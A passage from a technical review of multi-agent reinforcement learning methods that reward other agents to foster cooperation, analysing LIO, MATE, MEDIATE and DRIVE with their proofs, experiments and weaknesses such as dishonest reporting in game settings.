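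LIO takes the idea of using a fresh episode from online cross-validation, which tunes settings such as learning rates during training. That technique applies a setting in one update, then uses new data to measure whether the update helped. LIO treats the payments as the setting. Yang and colleagues also tried reusing the same episode for both updates, with a statistical correction for the change in policy. In a two-player Escape Room where only one agent could pay, the payer in this version earned less, paid more than necessary and had results that varied more between runs.

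### Who bears the cost

If paying cost nothing, a giver would have no reason to stop paying for behaviour that doesn't help it. The incentive function therefore maximises the return in the fresh episode minus a charge for the payments in the earlier one:

$$J^i - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j \neq i} \left| r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i_t, a^{-i}_t) \right|$$

The cost coefficient $\alpha$ sets how heavily payments count.

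Only the incentive function is trained on this cost. The policy learns from extrinsic reward and payments received, without subtracting payments made. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not be penalised for payments because it does not decide them. Suppose a harvester in Cleanup pays its partner for cleaning while it picks apples. If the payment were subtracted from the return used to train the harvester's policy, the harvester would learn to avoid whatever it was doing when it paid, including picking apples.

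The coefficient $\alpha$ is hard to set because the cost pushes payments down from the first update, while both sides need time to learn what the payments do. If $\alpha$ is too large, payments fall to zero before either side has learned from them. If it is zero, the giver may keep making useless payments. Yang and colleagues report that values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well.

The matrix suggests why such small values were necessary. If agent 2 cooperates with probability $\theta_2$, raising $\eta_C$ by 1 raises the expected payment by $\theta_2$, and the giver's gradient in a single round becomes $2\kappa - \alpha\theta_2$. With $\kappa$ at 0.001 and $\theta_2$ at 0.5, this is positive only if $\alpha$ is below 0.004. A giver that counted its payments in full, with $\alpha = 1$, would cut them. LIO counts only the benefit from one recipient update in one episode, although a recipient that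 becomes more cooperative usually stays that way for a while. A small $\alpha$ roughly makes up for the benefits this leaves out. Yang and colleagues suggest that a giver could instead differentiate through several recipient updates, which would count more of the benefit but require more computation.

It also means that LIO's payments are far from zero-sum transfers. In Cleanup, $\alpha$ was 0.0001, so a payment of 2 added 2 to the recipient's reward but took only 0.0002 from the giver's objective. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $\alpha$ was zero. In Escape Room, it was nominally 1, but a separate optimiser applied the cost at one tenth of the learning rate used for the benefit. In their own learning, givers therefore gave up almost none of the reward that led recipients to cooperate.

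### The convergence proof and its limits

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They assume that the agents have no memory, follow exact gradients instead of estimates from episodes, and play endless rounds discounted by $\gamma$. Agent 2 then updates its probability of cooperating by

$$\hat\theta_2 = \theta_2 + \frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\left(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1\right)$$

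so it becomes more cooperative only if it receives over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. Agent 1 puts $\hat\theta_2$ into its own expected reward and differentiates with respect to its payments. With a step size of $\mu$, its updates are

$$\Delta\eta_C = \frac{2\kappa\mu}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \Delta\eta_D = -\frac{2\kappa\mu}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The 2 in each numerator is what agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates instead of defecting. Agent 1's own move and the payments it receives from agent 2 cancel out, so the updates are all the same size, and each one widens the gap between $\eta_C$ and $\eta_D$ by $4\kappa\mu/(1-\gamma)^2$. The gap must eventually exceed 1, and from then on agent 2 cooperates more after every update. Agent 1 becomes cooperative in the same way, because agent 2 also pays agent 1.

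The argument is sound for these equations, but they include no cost for giving rewards, so $\eta_C$ keeps growing even beyond 2, the most that agent 2's cooperation is worth to agent 1. Yang and colleagues also set the cost to zero when they trained agents on this game, so the experiment does not test whether cooperation would survive if givers had to bear the cost.

The equations also allow $\theta_2$ to leave the range from 0 to 1. If both payments start at zero, agent 2 becomes less cooperative with every update until the gap reaches 1, and $\theta_2$ falls by about $(1-\gamma)/(8\mu)$ in total. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a giver's step size of 0.001, the nominal values in the experiments, the drop is 1.25. This figure is only indicative, because the optimiser in the experiments rescaled the giver's steps, but a drop of that size would take $\theta_2$ below zero from any starting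 point. A real probability stops at zero, where agent 2 always defects. A slightly higher payment then makes no difference to agent 2's update, so the giver's gradient vanishes before the gap reaches 1.

Forced exploration probably kept the trained agents out of this trap. At first they chose every move at random, and the share of random moves fell to 1 per cent over the first 5,000 of 60,000 episodes. Agent 2 therefore kept cooperating some of the time while agent 1 learned how much reward to give.

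Half of the widening of the gap in the proof comes from lowering $\eta_D$, which soon becomes negative and so acts as a fine. If both payments start at zero, the gap reaches 1 when agent 1 pays 0.5 for cooperation and fines defection 0.5. The trained incentive functions could not output negative rewards, so they had to pay more than 1 for cooperation. Raising $\eta_C$ alone widens the gap half as fast, which gives agent 2 more time to learn to defect.

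Even so, the trained agents behaved as the proof predicts. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents finished near a joint reward of −2, the total for mutual cooperation. Both players had to use LIO, because an LIO agent paired with a plain learner kept defecting while its partner cooperated.

### Shaping others through moves or through payments

The pairs of LIO agents did about as well as LOLA, the best-known method of opponent shaping, had done on the same game. LOLA stands for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A LOLA agent chooses its own policy parameters to maximise

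$$J^i(\theta^i,\ \theta^j + \Delta\theta^j)$$

where $\Delta\theta^j$ is the update that it expects the other agent to make next. That update depends on how agent $i$ behaves, so agent $i$ can benefit from behaving in a way that makes cooperation the more rewarding thing for agent $j$ to learn. LIO also maximises the return that follows the other agent's update, but it does so by varying payments.

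Yang and colleagues see several advantages in this. A LOLA agent must use the same actions to earn reward and to influence its opponent, whereas a LIO agent can pick apples while rewarding another agent for cleaning. LOLA also approximates the effect of the opponent's update with a Taylor expansion and drops a term containing $\nabla_{\theta^i}\nabla_{\theta^j} J^i$, which is generally not zero. The corresponding term in LIO is zero because the rewards an agent gives don't directly enter its own extrinsic return. Finally, a LOLA agent predicts its opponent's update before it happens, while a LIO agent measures the effect afterwards. The weaker results of the version that reused a single episode support this last point.

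The comparison comes from the inventors of LIO, but others have criticised LOLA too. Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2023), in *IQ-Flow*, note that LOLA can behave arrogantly towards opponents, a problem that a later algorithm called SOS was designed to fix. They also note that LOLA and LIO share the weakness of needing either access to the other agents' parameters or a model of them. A LIO agent also needs a channel through which it can add to the opponent's reward, whereas a LOLA agent can influence any opponent that learns from the game.

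### Escape Room with two, three and five agents

In Escape Room, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents pull a lever, and each of them loses 1 for doing so. Yang and colleagues also let the baseline agents reward others, to test whether LIO's way of learning matters. Some policy-gradient and LOLA agents could give a reward of fixed size (2, 1.5 or 1.1 for policy gradient), while others could choose any amount up to the cap.

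Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the highest possible total reward, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. Baselines that could reward other agents solved the game in some runs and failed in others. In a five-player game that needs three agents at the lever, LIO reached the optimum of 17, with two agents earning 10 each and three losing 1 each.

The baselines faced a larger penalty for giving rewards, though. A policy-gradient agent lost as much reward as it gave, and this loss was included in the return that trained its policy. Removing the penalty would have removed the pressure to stop giving, but a gift would still have taken time to benefit the giver. The results therefore don't show how much of LIO's advantage comes from its gradient and how much from its smaller penalty.

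Another baseline, in the version with one payer, addressed the delay more directly. The payer kept the same policy for many episodes while the recipient learned, and was then rewarded with its average extrinsic return in a set of test episodes. This let ordinary reinforcement learning take the effect of the payer's gifts into account. The payer's results improved, but much more slowly than LIO's, and the method was practical only when the recipient learned fast. LOLA found the cooperative solution in two of 20 runs of this game.

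Yang and colleagues also examined which actions agents were paid for. After training, they classified each agent as a cooperator if it was more likely to go to the lever, or a winner if it was more likely to go to the door. Cooperators had received payments for pulling the lever and very little for anything else. Winners ended up receiving almost nothing, because cooperators gained nothing by paying them.

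With three players, cooperators at around episode 50,000 still received between 0.5 and 1 for pulling the lever, less than the 1 they lost by pulling it. A recipient that already favours the lever, and explores less and less, may never learn that it would now do better by staying at the start. A giver that models the recipient's learning can exploit this by giving smaller rewards. The group's total reward can then be close to its maximum while the cooperators lose reward.

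### A cleaner and a harvester

Cleanup is a harder test, because cooperation takes many steps and the giver has to recognise it. Yang and colleagues trained two agents on each of two small maps, with five runs per method. Apples grow at a maximum rate of 0.3 on the 10×10 map, compared with 0.5 on the other map, and stop growing at a pollution level of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Every episode starts with no apples and a river too polluted to produce any.

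LIO agents collected far more apples on both maps than actor-critic agents, which are policy-gradient agents with a learned estimate of future reward. They also outperformed inequity-averse agents and came close to a centrally trained pair that maximised the joint reward. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The actor-critic agents also learned to clean, but both then rushed to the apples. In the accompanying videos, titled *Learning to Incentive Other Learning Agents*, the inequity-averse agents cooperate somewhat but divide the work less clearly. Specialising probably helps because an episode lasts only 50 steps, and an agent that does both jobs spends many of them walking.

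To find out which behavior the harvester rewarded, Yang and colleagues saved it at different stages of training and paired it with three scripted agents. One moved around in the river without cleaning, another cleaned waste, and a third fired the cleaning beam but missed. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 on the smaller map, the harvester gave the successful cleaner much more reward than the one that missed. After episode 40,000, it also rewarded missed shots.

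By then its real partner hardly ever missed when cleaning. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harvester had "forgotten" the difference between cleaning and missing. The objective fits this explanation, because its benefit and cost both depend on payments in episodes the agents play. If the partner never misses, the harvester never pays for a miss, and no update corrects the reward its network would give for one. A new partner could then fire at nothing and collect the reward.

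More exploration should reduce the problem. In Escape Room, where agents kept making a fair number of random moves, payments remained accurate throughout training. But random moves also reduce the reward that a cooperating group earns, and they can disrupt learning in other ways. Around episode 30,000 on the smaller Cleanup map, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a time. Yang and colleagues attribute such lapses to payments for the wrong actions while agents are still exploring.

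### Estimating the recipient

In the basic version of LIO, the giver differentiates through the recipient's actual update and so needs its actual parameters. Agents with different owners are unlikely to share these. Yang and colleagues therefore built a decentralised version in which each giver estimates them from behaviour. After an episode, it finds the parameters that make the recipient's observed moves most probable:

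$$\theta^j_{\text{est}} = \arg\max_{\theta^j} \sum_t \log \pi_{\theta^j}(a^j_t \mid o^j_t)$$

The giver then simulates the update such a recipient would make and differentiates through the simulation. This version also solved the two- and three-player Escape Rooms, although it learned more slowly.

The giver still has to know what the recipient observes, what it does, how much extrinsic reward it gets, and that it learns by reinforcement learning. Without this information, the giver could not predict how a payment will change the recipient's policy, and this prediction is the core of LIO. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent needs to see these things anyway to pay sensibly. This seems too strong, because an apple-picker could pay a cleaner whenever the river gets cleaner, without knowing what the cleaner sees or earns.

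### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Yang and colleagues' paper on LIO, published three largely favourable reviews of it. One reviewer asked for stronger baselines, in particular Social Influence, which rewards an agent for affecting what others do and had performed well in Cleanup with larger groups. The reviewer also regretted that the largest experiment had only three agents and recommended tests with five, seven or ten.

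Yang and colleagues answered the question about baselines with an indirect comparison. On the original five-agent Cleanup map, inequity-averse agents had scored about 250 after 160 million steps, while Social Influence had scored 200 after 300 million. LIO had beaten inequity aversion in their own experiments, so they inferred that it would also compare well with Social Influence. This is weak evidence, because LIO's win came with two agents on a much smaller map and under different rules.

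To address scale, they added the five-player Escape Room and pointed out that the chain rule has one term per recipient, so a giver's computation grows only linearly with group size. If everyone gives, the total number of terms grows faster, from 20 with five agents to 90 with ten, but remains manageable. It is harder for each giver to pick out one recipient's effect on the giver's own return while all the others are learning too. Escape Room hardly tests this, because it has only a handful of positions and its episodes last at most five steps. The reviewer nevertheless raised the score. Dong and colleagues later tested LIO in Cleanup and found that it became less effective beyond three agents, which supported the concern.

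Another reviewer questioned the word "decentralised", since LIO agents can see the global state and the other agents' actions. Yang and colleagues use the word to mean that no agent can directly optimise social welfare, regardless of what it observes. The same reviewer asked how incentives and collective return change with the cost coefficient, and expected a lower coefficient to blur the roles of winner and cooperator and reduce the group's total return. Yang and colleagues agreed that such a test would be informative, but did not publish one. The omission matters because the coefficient also determines how much of the incentive comes from reward that no agent gives up.

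The remaining reviewer asked what the currency of such rewards might be outside a simulation. In training, a reward works because the recipient's learning algorithm adds it directly to the return, but an independent agent would need a reason to value it.

### What later tests found

Newer methods have outperformed LIO, mostly in comparisons run by their designers. *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that MATE, a protocol for exchanging fixed-size rewards, produced significantly more cooperation than earlier forms of peer incentivization. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) lists LIO among the methods that MATE had beaten on both total reward and equality, and adds that LIO has the extra burden of training a second model to set the payments.

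Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, training LIO and several competing methods with the same policy-gradient algorithm, 20 times each. LIO agents again cooperated well in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In two-player Coin, LIO's agents were less cooperative than those trained with MATE, with the new protocol DRIVE, or with POLA-DiCE, an opponent-shaping method whose scores came from earlier work. MATE and DRIVE also led in Coin with four agents and Harvest with twelve. When the scale of the rewards changed during training, LIO did even worse in every game except four-player Coin. Phan and Altmann helped design both MATE and DRIVE, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

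Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025), in *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, tested whether LIO's incentives last by retraining it in Cleanup under altered conditions. They examined whether the incentive function needs built-in knowledge of the task, probably meaning the signal it received in the original experiments showing which agents had fired the cleaning beam. That signal points the giver towards the behaviour worth rewarding. They also started agents at random positions, with the option of giving them unequal power to incentivize. LIO proved sensitive to these changes.

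Guresti and colleagues then froze the trained incentive functions and reset the agents' exploration, so that recipients again tried moves they had abandoned. Good incentives should steer them back to cooperation without further adjustment, but LIO did not reliably produce incentives that kept the system stable. One possible reason is that the giver's rewards are accurate only for behaviour it has recently seen, as with the harvester that rewarded missed shots. LIO's incentive functions may therefore work better during continued training, while the giver keeps correcting them, than as fixed rules for new or newly exploring agents.

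## Reciprocal exchange by fixed protocol: MATE and DRIVE

If agents all follow a fixed rule for exchanging rewards, they don't have to learn what rewards to give, as LIO agents must. They learn only how to play the game, while the rule determines when an agent rewards or penalises its neighbours. MATE agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, while agents in the newer DRIVE exchange the differences between their rewards.

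### Tokens and replies

MATE stands for Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange. Phan and colleagues designed it so that an agent thanks its neighbours whenever it is doing at least as well as it expected. After each step, agent $i$ calculates

$$\text{MI}_i(r) = r + \gamma V_i(\tau_{t+1}) - V_i(\tau_t)$$

Here $r$ is a reward, $V_i$ is the agent's learned estimate of its future reward, and $\tau_t$ is what it has observed up to step $t$. The result, called monotonic improvement, is positive if the agent's reward and prospects together exceed what it expected one step earlier. The exchange then has two phases:

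- In the request phase, agent $i$ sends a token worth $x$ to each neighbour if $\text{MI}_i(r_i) \geq 0$. Its neighbours are usually the agents it can see.
- In the response phase, each neighbour $j$ adds the token to its own reward. If $\text{MI}_j(r_j + x) \geq 0$, it replies with $+x$. Otherwise the token has not made up for what agent $j$ lost, and it replies with $-x$.

Each agent learns from its extrinsic reward plus the largest request and the smallest reply it received:

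$$\hat r_i = r_i + \max_j x_j + \min_j y_j$$

A term is zero if no such message arrived. Phan and colleagues use the minimum instead of a sum so that satisfied neighbours cannot outweigh a single exploited one. This also limits an agent's loss to $x$ and its gain to $2x$ per step, however many neighbours it has.

Unlike gifts or LIO's rewards, the replies can penalise an agent. The exchange resembles tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its opponent's last move, but MATE agents don't need to know which moves count as cooperation. Sending a token doesn't reduce the sender's own reward, so the exchange adds reward from outside the game. MATE changes only the reward, so it works with any learning algorithm. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) applies it to quantum learners.

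### How large the token must be

Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects while the other cooperates. The defector earns T, is satisfied and sends a token. The cooperator earns S and gains $x$, but if it is still worse off than it expected, it replies with $-x$. If both cooperate, each receives a token and a positive reply. If both defect, both are assumed to be dissatisfied and send nothing. The rewards for the row player are then:

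| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R + 2x | S + x |
| **Defect** | T − x | P |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if $R + 2x \geq T - x$, which means $x \geq (T-R)/3$. Against a defector, it is at least as good if $S + x \geq P$, which means $x \geq P - S$. Altmann and colleagues combine the two conditions:

$$x \geq \max\left(P - S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right)$$

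In the standard matrix, T, R, P and S are 0, −1, −2 and −3. $P - S$ is 1 and $(T-R)/3$ is 1/3, so the token must be at least 1, the larger of the two. With a token of 1, an agent facing a cooperator gets 1 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. An agent facing a defector gets −2 either way.

If every reward is ten times as large, the dilemma is the same, but the token must now be at least 10. With a token of 1, cooperating against a cooperator brings −10 + 2 = −8, while defecting brings 0 − 1 = −1, which is better by 7. Against a defector, cooperating brings −29 and defecting brings −20, which is better by 9.

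The condition sets only a minimum token size, but a token can also be too large, because the penalty applies only if the exploited agent refuses the token. In Coin, a player loses 2 when the other takes its coin. A token of 1 makes up for only half of that, so the owner probably refuses it, and the taker ends up with 1 − 1 = 0. If all rewards are divided by ten, the owner loses only 0.2, less than the token is worth. The owner accepts, and the taker ends up with 0.1 + 1, as much as it could get for a coin of its own colour.

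The calculation also treats the agents' expectations as fixed, although the agents learn them. Two players that have come to expect mutual defection may no longer find it worse than expected, and could start rewarding each other for it. Phan and colleagues saw something similar in Harvest with a token value of 4. Agents earned more by rewarding one another for doing nothing than by picking apples, and only those without neighbours picked greedily.

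### MATE in the test games

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times, with a token value of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE did about as well as LIO and LOLA. A simpler version of MATE, in which agents compared each reward with their own past average and ignored expected future rewards, ended in mutual defection.

In Coin with two and four agents, MATE achieved the highest collective return, with LIO second by the end of training in the four-agent game. In the two-agent game, one LIO agent typically collected most of the coins and rewarded the other for staying away. In Harvest with six agents, all learning methods did similarly well. With twelve agents, those trained with LIO, gifts or no incentives improved at first but then began to tag one another and overharvest, while MATE agents kept the orchard productive.

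The size of the token mattered most in four-agent Coin. Phan and colleagues tested values of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and only 1 worked well. With larger tokens, one agent often managed to "bribe" the others to move elsewhere and then collected the coins alone. In later tests that included 1.5, it worked slightly better than 1, but the range of workable values narrowed as the group grew.

### Agreeing on a token

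Those later tests come from Altmann and colleagues, who developed MEDIATE to let MATE agents set the token themselves. They first tested agents with different tokens. In two-player Coin, cooperation was highest when both agents used a token of 1 or both used 2, and lower when one used 1 and the other 2. The agent with the larger token has more influence over its partner than its partner has over it.

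MEDIATE therefore has one step that adjusts each agent's token and another that makes the tokens equal. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and updates it after every epoch, a batch of ten episodes:

$$x_i \leftarrow \max\left(x_i + 0.1 \cdot \frac{\tilde V_i^{\text{new}} - \tilde V_i^{\text{old}}}{\tilde V_i^{\text{old}}} \cdot |r_i^{\min}|,\ 0\right)$$

Here $\tilde V_i$ is the median of the agent's average value estimates, and $r_i^{\min}$ is the lowest reward it has received. If its estimates rise by 10 per cent and its lowest reward is −2, the token grows by 0.02.

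The agents then compute the average of their tokens without revealing them. Each splits its token into random shares that add up to the token, keeps one and sends the rest to the others. A token of 0.9 might become 0.5, −0.3 and 0.7. Each agent adds up the shares it holds and sends everyone the sum. These sums add up to the total of all the tokens, so dividing that total by the number of agents gives the average.

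Altmann and colleagues compared the methods over eight runs each. The table gives the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour. In the isolated version of MEDIATE, agents apply the next update to their own previous token, while in the synchronised version they apply it to the agreed token.

| Method | Two agents, rewards divided by ten | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 |
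| MEDIATE, synchronised | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Adjusted tokens without agreement | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| No incentives | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Six agents that adjusted the tokens without agreeing on them did hardly better than six agents without incentives. In Harvest, all the methods had collective returns within 5 per cent of one another, and MATE did slightly worse than agents without incentives.

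Under this update, a token cannot grow if the agent's lowest reward is zero, so it would stay at 0.1 in versions of Cleanup where nobody ever loses reward. The averaging also relies on agents submitting honest tokens. An agent can raise the common token by submitting an inflated one, and the others cannot notice because the shares are secret.

In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026), agents share their improvement signals, and each sets its token to the change in the neighbourhood's total. An agent that earns a positive reward while this total falls also penalises itself. In five trials of four-agent Coin, collective return was about 50 per cent higher than with MATE and a token of 1, and slightly higher than with a token of 1.5. Without the self-penalty, the agents did not learn to cooperate. Much of the benefit therefore seems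 to come from this penalty, which acts like guilt in inequity aversion.

### Exchanging differences instead of tokens

DRIVE, or Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange, has no token to set. An agent whose improvement signal is at least zero sends its current reward $r_i$ to its neighbours. Each neighbour $j$ replies with the difference between its own average reward in the current epoch and the reward it was sent:

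$$\Delta_{ij} = \bar r_j - r_i$$

Agent $i$ then learns from

$$r_i^{\text{DRIVE}} = r_i - \min_j \Delta_{ji} + \min_j \Delta_{ij}$$

The last term is the lowest reply the agent received. The middle term is the lowest reply it gave. This term is subtracted, so a negative reply raises the agent's reward.

Suppose agent 1 repeatedly defects in the standard matrix while agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 earns 0 and sends that number as a request. Agent 2's average has fallen to −3, so it replies with −3 − 0 = −3. Agent 1's reward becomes 0 − 3 = −3. Agent 2, which was doing too badly to send a request, gets −3 + 3 = 0. The exchange has swapped their payoffs, leaving the defector with S and the exploited agent with T. If both cooperate or both defect, their rewards equal their averages, so the differences are zero.

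| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | 0 |
| **Defect** | −3 | −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 whatever the other player does. The exchange makes cooperating better in any Prisoner's Dilemma, because R is greater than S and T is greater than P.

The full swap requires repeated defection. If the players have cooperated for a long time, agent 2's average is about −1 when agent 1 first defects, so the reply is −1. Agent 1 ends up with −1, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. The penalty grows as agent 2's average falls. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that a single lucky or unlucky step would not trigger a large transfer.

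Unlike MATE, DRIVE creates no reward between two players, because one gains exactly what the other loses. In larger groups, it can. If a defector earns 0 and its three neighbours average −3, each neighbour gains 3, but the defector loses only 3 in total.

Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE makes cooperation a dominant strategy in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof assumes that the averages have settled and that the exploited agent sends no request. They state that the proof concerns incentives and does not guarantee that learning agents will converge to cooperation. Another proof covers networks in which each agent plays a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with every neighbour, if each pair runs its own exchange. The evidence that DRIVE produces cooperation in Coin and Harvest is experimental.

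### When the rewards change

If every reward is multiplied by $c > 0$ and shifted by $b$, the shift cancels out of the difference:

$$(c\,\bar r_j + b) - (c\,r_i + b) = c\,\Delta_{ij}$$

Multiplying every reward by ten changes the reply to a persistent defector from −3 to −30, and cooperating is then better than defecting by 20. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the reply at −3, because the defector earns 5 and the exploited agent averages 2.

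The agents also normalise their returns in each epoch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes $c$ and $b$, so the agents learn exactly as they would have from the original rewards. The result extends to sequential games, but there it shows only that rescaling does not affect DRIVE, not that DRIVE leads to cooperation. It also requires all agents' rewards to change in the same way, and it excludes changes such as capping high rewards.

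Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with MATE, LIO and inequity aversion over 4,000 epochs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE was slightly more cooperative than MATE in four-agent Coin and slightly less so in Harvest. They then repeated the tests with four ways of changing the rewards:

- a linear increase from the original size to five times that size
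- an exponential decay to about 2 per cent of the original size
- a stepwise increase, which starts at ten times the original size and adds 1 to this factor every 1,000 epochs
- a damped cosine, which shrinks the rewards almost to zero three times and lets them recover to a lower peak each time.

DRIVE learned about as well as before under the first three. Under the cosine, cooperation dipped when the rewards were close to zero and then recovered. It dipped because the dilemma nearly disappears at those points.

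MATE, with its token fixed at 1, became much less cooperative in every case except Harvest with the linear increase, and sometimes did worse than agents without incentives. The minimum token largely explains the exception. In a two-agent version of Harvest, Altmann and colleagues estimated T, R, P and S at 0.9, 0.3, 0.06 and −0.01 per step, so the token must be at least 0.2. The linear increase raises this minimum fivefold, to 1, by the end of training, so the fixed token was just large enough throughout. The stepwise increase would have required a token of at least 2 from the start. In two-player Coin, similar estimates give a minimum of 0.5, which the linear increase pushes above 1 after 1,000 epochs.

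In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO agents could give a reward of at most 3. Under the stepwise increase, a reward had to exceed at least 10 to make cooperation worthwhile, so LIO could not have succeeded no matter how well it learned. LIO was also unstable under the cosine. It may have held up in four-agent Coin only because its agents cooperated little there to begin with. In Phan and colleagues' tests, only 30 to 40 per cent of the coins that LIO agents collected were their own, against 25 per cent by chance.

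The comparison with inequity aversion is less informative. Altmann and colleagues set the guilt coefficient to 0.05, well below the 1/3 it must exceed in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Scaling the rewards does not change that threshold, because guilt is proportional to the difference in rewards. Inequity aversion therefore fails in this game because of the chosen coefficient, not the changing rewards.

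### Agents that break the protocol

Both protocols rely on agents following the rules, but an owner might change the rules its own agent follows to benefit it. Phan and colleagues tested MATE with one agent that either ignored the exchange completely, sent no requests or disregarded the replies. In four-agent Coin, all three deviations reduced cooperation, though it remained higher than without incentives. Ignoring the exchange did the most harm. In Harvest, where agents communicate only with those nearby, none of the three had a noticeable effect. Lost messages also did more harm in Coin, where cooperation fell when 10 per cent of messages failed, than in Harvest, where it held up with failure rates of up to 40 per cent.

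DRIVE agents also have to report numbers truthfully. Altmann and colleagues examined the main violations with worked examples.

A defector that sends no request receives no reply, so it keeps T and its partner stays at S. Altmann and colleagues argue that the defector also forgoes the benefits of the exchange and gains no stable advantage. This seems too optimistic, because a reply raises the requester's reward only if all the neighbours that reply have averages above that reward, which is unlikely when the requester is exploiting them. In the two-player game, a successful defector loses nothing by sending no request. It can still answer requests, and so receive compensation if its partner defects.

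If the exploited agent withholds its reply, the defector again keeps T. But the exploited agent has little reason to do so, because replying would raise its reward from S to T. If the defector exploits several neighbours, one honest reply is enough to penalise it.

False replies are more dangerous. Suppose two cooperators earn −1 each, but agent 2 claims that its average is −3. It replies −2, which reduces agent 1's reward to −3. If agent 2 uses the same false number for its own reward, it ends up with 1. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that such replies can penalise honest agents, but argue that the mechanism survives as long as most replies are truthful. However, only the lowest reply counts, so a single liar who claims to be badly off can penalise an honest agent even when every other reply is truthful. The same rule does allow honest replies to stop a liar from protecting a defector.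 A defector can also lie in its request. If it reports −3 instead of 0, the difference is zero and it loses nothing.

Their broader reply is that partial compliance weakens cooperation gradually. A defector that sends requests is still penalised if at least one neighbour it harms replies truthfully. For this to work across a network, every agent needs at least one compliant neighbour. In a fully connected group, one compliant requester and one compliant responder are enough. But honest neighbours cannot penalise a defector that never sends a request, however many of them there are. Altmann and colleagues say this limitation applies to any peer scheme based on self-reported signals. LIO avoids this problem because its givers respond to the moves they observe.

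### Agents that are merely better placed

Even honest reports can mislead, because a high reward doesn't always come from exploiting others. In DRIVE, a requester's reward plus the lowest reply equals the lowest average among the neighbours that reply. An agent that collects its own coin earns 1 and harms nobody, but if its partner averages 0.1 per step, the agent loses 0.9 to the partner. Such transfers go both ways when agents are alike, but mostly one way when one agent is permanently better placed.

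DRIVE has the same problem as inequity aversion in Demir and colleagues' unequal Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation there gives one player −1 and the other −6. If the better-placed player sends a request, the reply is −6 + 1 = −5, so that player loses 5 for cooperating. A loss of 5 in every round would not change which move is better. But in Harvest, where the difference in rewards depends on how much an agent picks, the loss could discourage a better-placed agent from picking apples at all. Altmann and colleagues' analysis of DRIVE assumes that all agents are alike.

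To compare agents by their own reward ranges, Demir and colleagues calculate

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

Here $e_i$ is a decaying running total of the agent's rewards, and the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest totals so far. In the unequal game, each player now has a standing of 0.67 when both cooperate and 0.33 when both defect, while a lone defector has 1 and the other player 0. Demir and colleagues also give a stronger social motive to agents with more influence over the environment, and let agents estimate one another's standing from messages between agents in view of each other.

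They tested the three changes together on inequity aversion and on Social Value Orientation (SVO), which penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' average reward and its own departs from a target. In one version of Coin, one agent received a reward of 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but the agent with the higher reward in particular struggled to learn it. With the changes, both agents learned to collect only their own coins, and did so faster.

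The errors were clearer in Harvest, where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the penalty for falling behind was so large that the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Under SVO, the low earners targeted the high earners with their beams, because removing those agents narrowed the reward gap. The corrected version of SVO eliminated this targeting and made harvesting more sustainable.

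Demir and colleagues set the strength of each agent's social motive by hand. For inequity aversion in Coin, for example, they used a weight of 4 for the low earner and 12 for the high earner. They applied all three changes at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

They did not test the correction with DRIVE. Comparing positions within each agent's range would remove the penalty of 5 in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, because both cooperators are at 0.67 of their ranges. But agents would then have to report their positions honestly, and a high earner could avoid a penalty by claiming to be near the bottom of its range.

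## Giving away a fixed share of one's reward

MATE and DRIVE agents exchange messages throughout the game, and an agent can sometimes gain by staying silent or lying. It may be simpler for each agent to commit in advance to passing on a fixed fraction of its reward, no matter what the others do. The recipients then earn more when the giver does, so they have a reason to help it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) works out how small that fraction can be.

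### How much each agent can keep

In the version that Willis and colleagues call reward exchange, each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent $i$ ends up with

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

These transfers are zero-sum. If $s$ is 1, every agent is fully selfish. If $s$ is $1/n$, every agent receives the group's average reward, so each does best by maximising social welfare.

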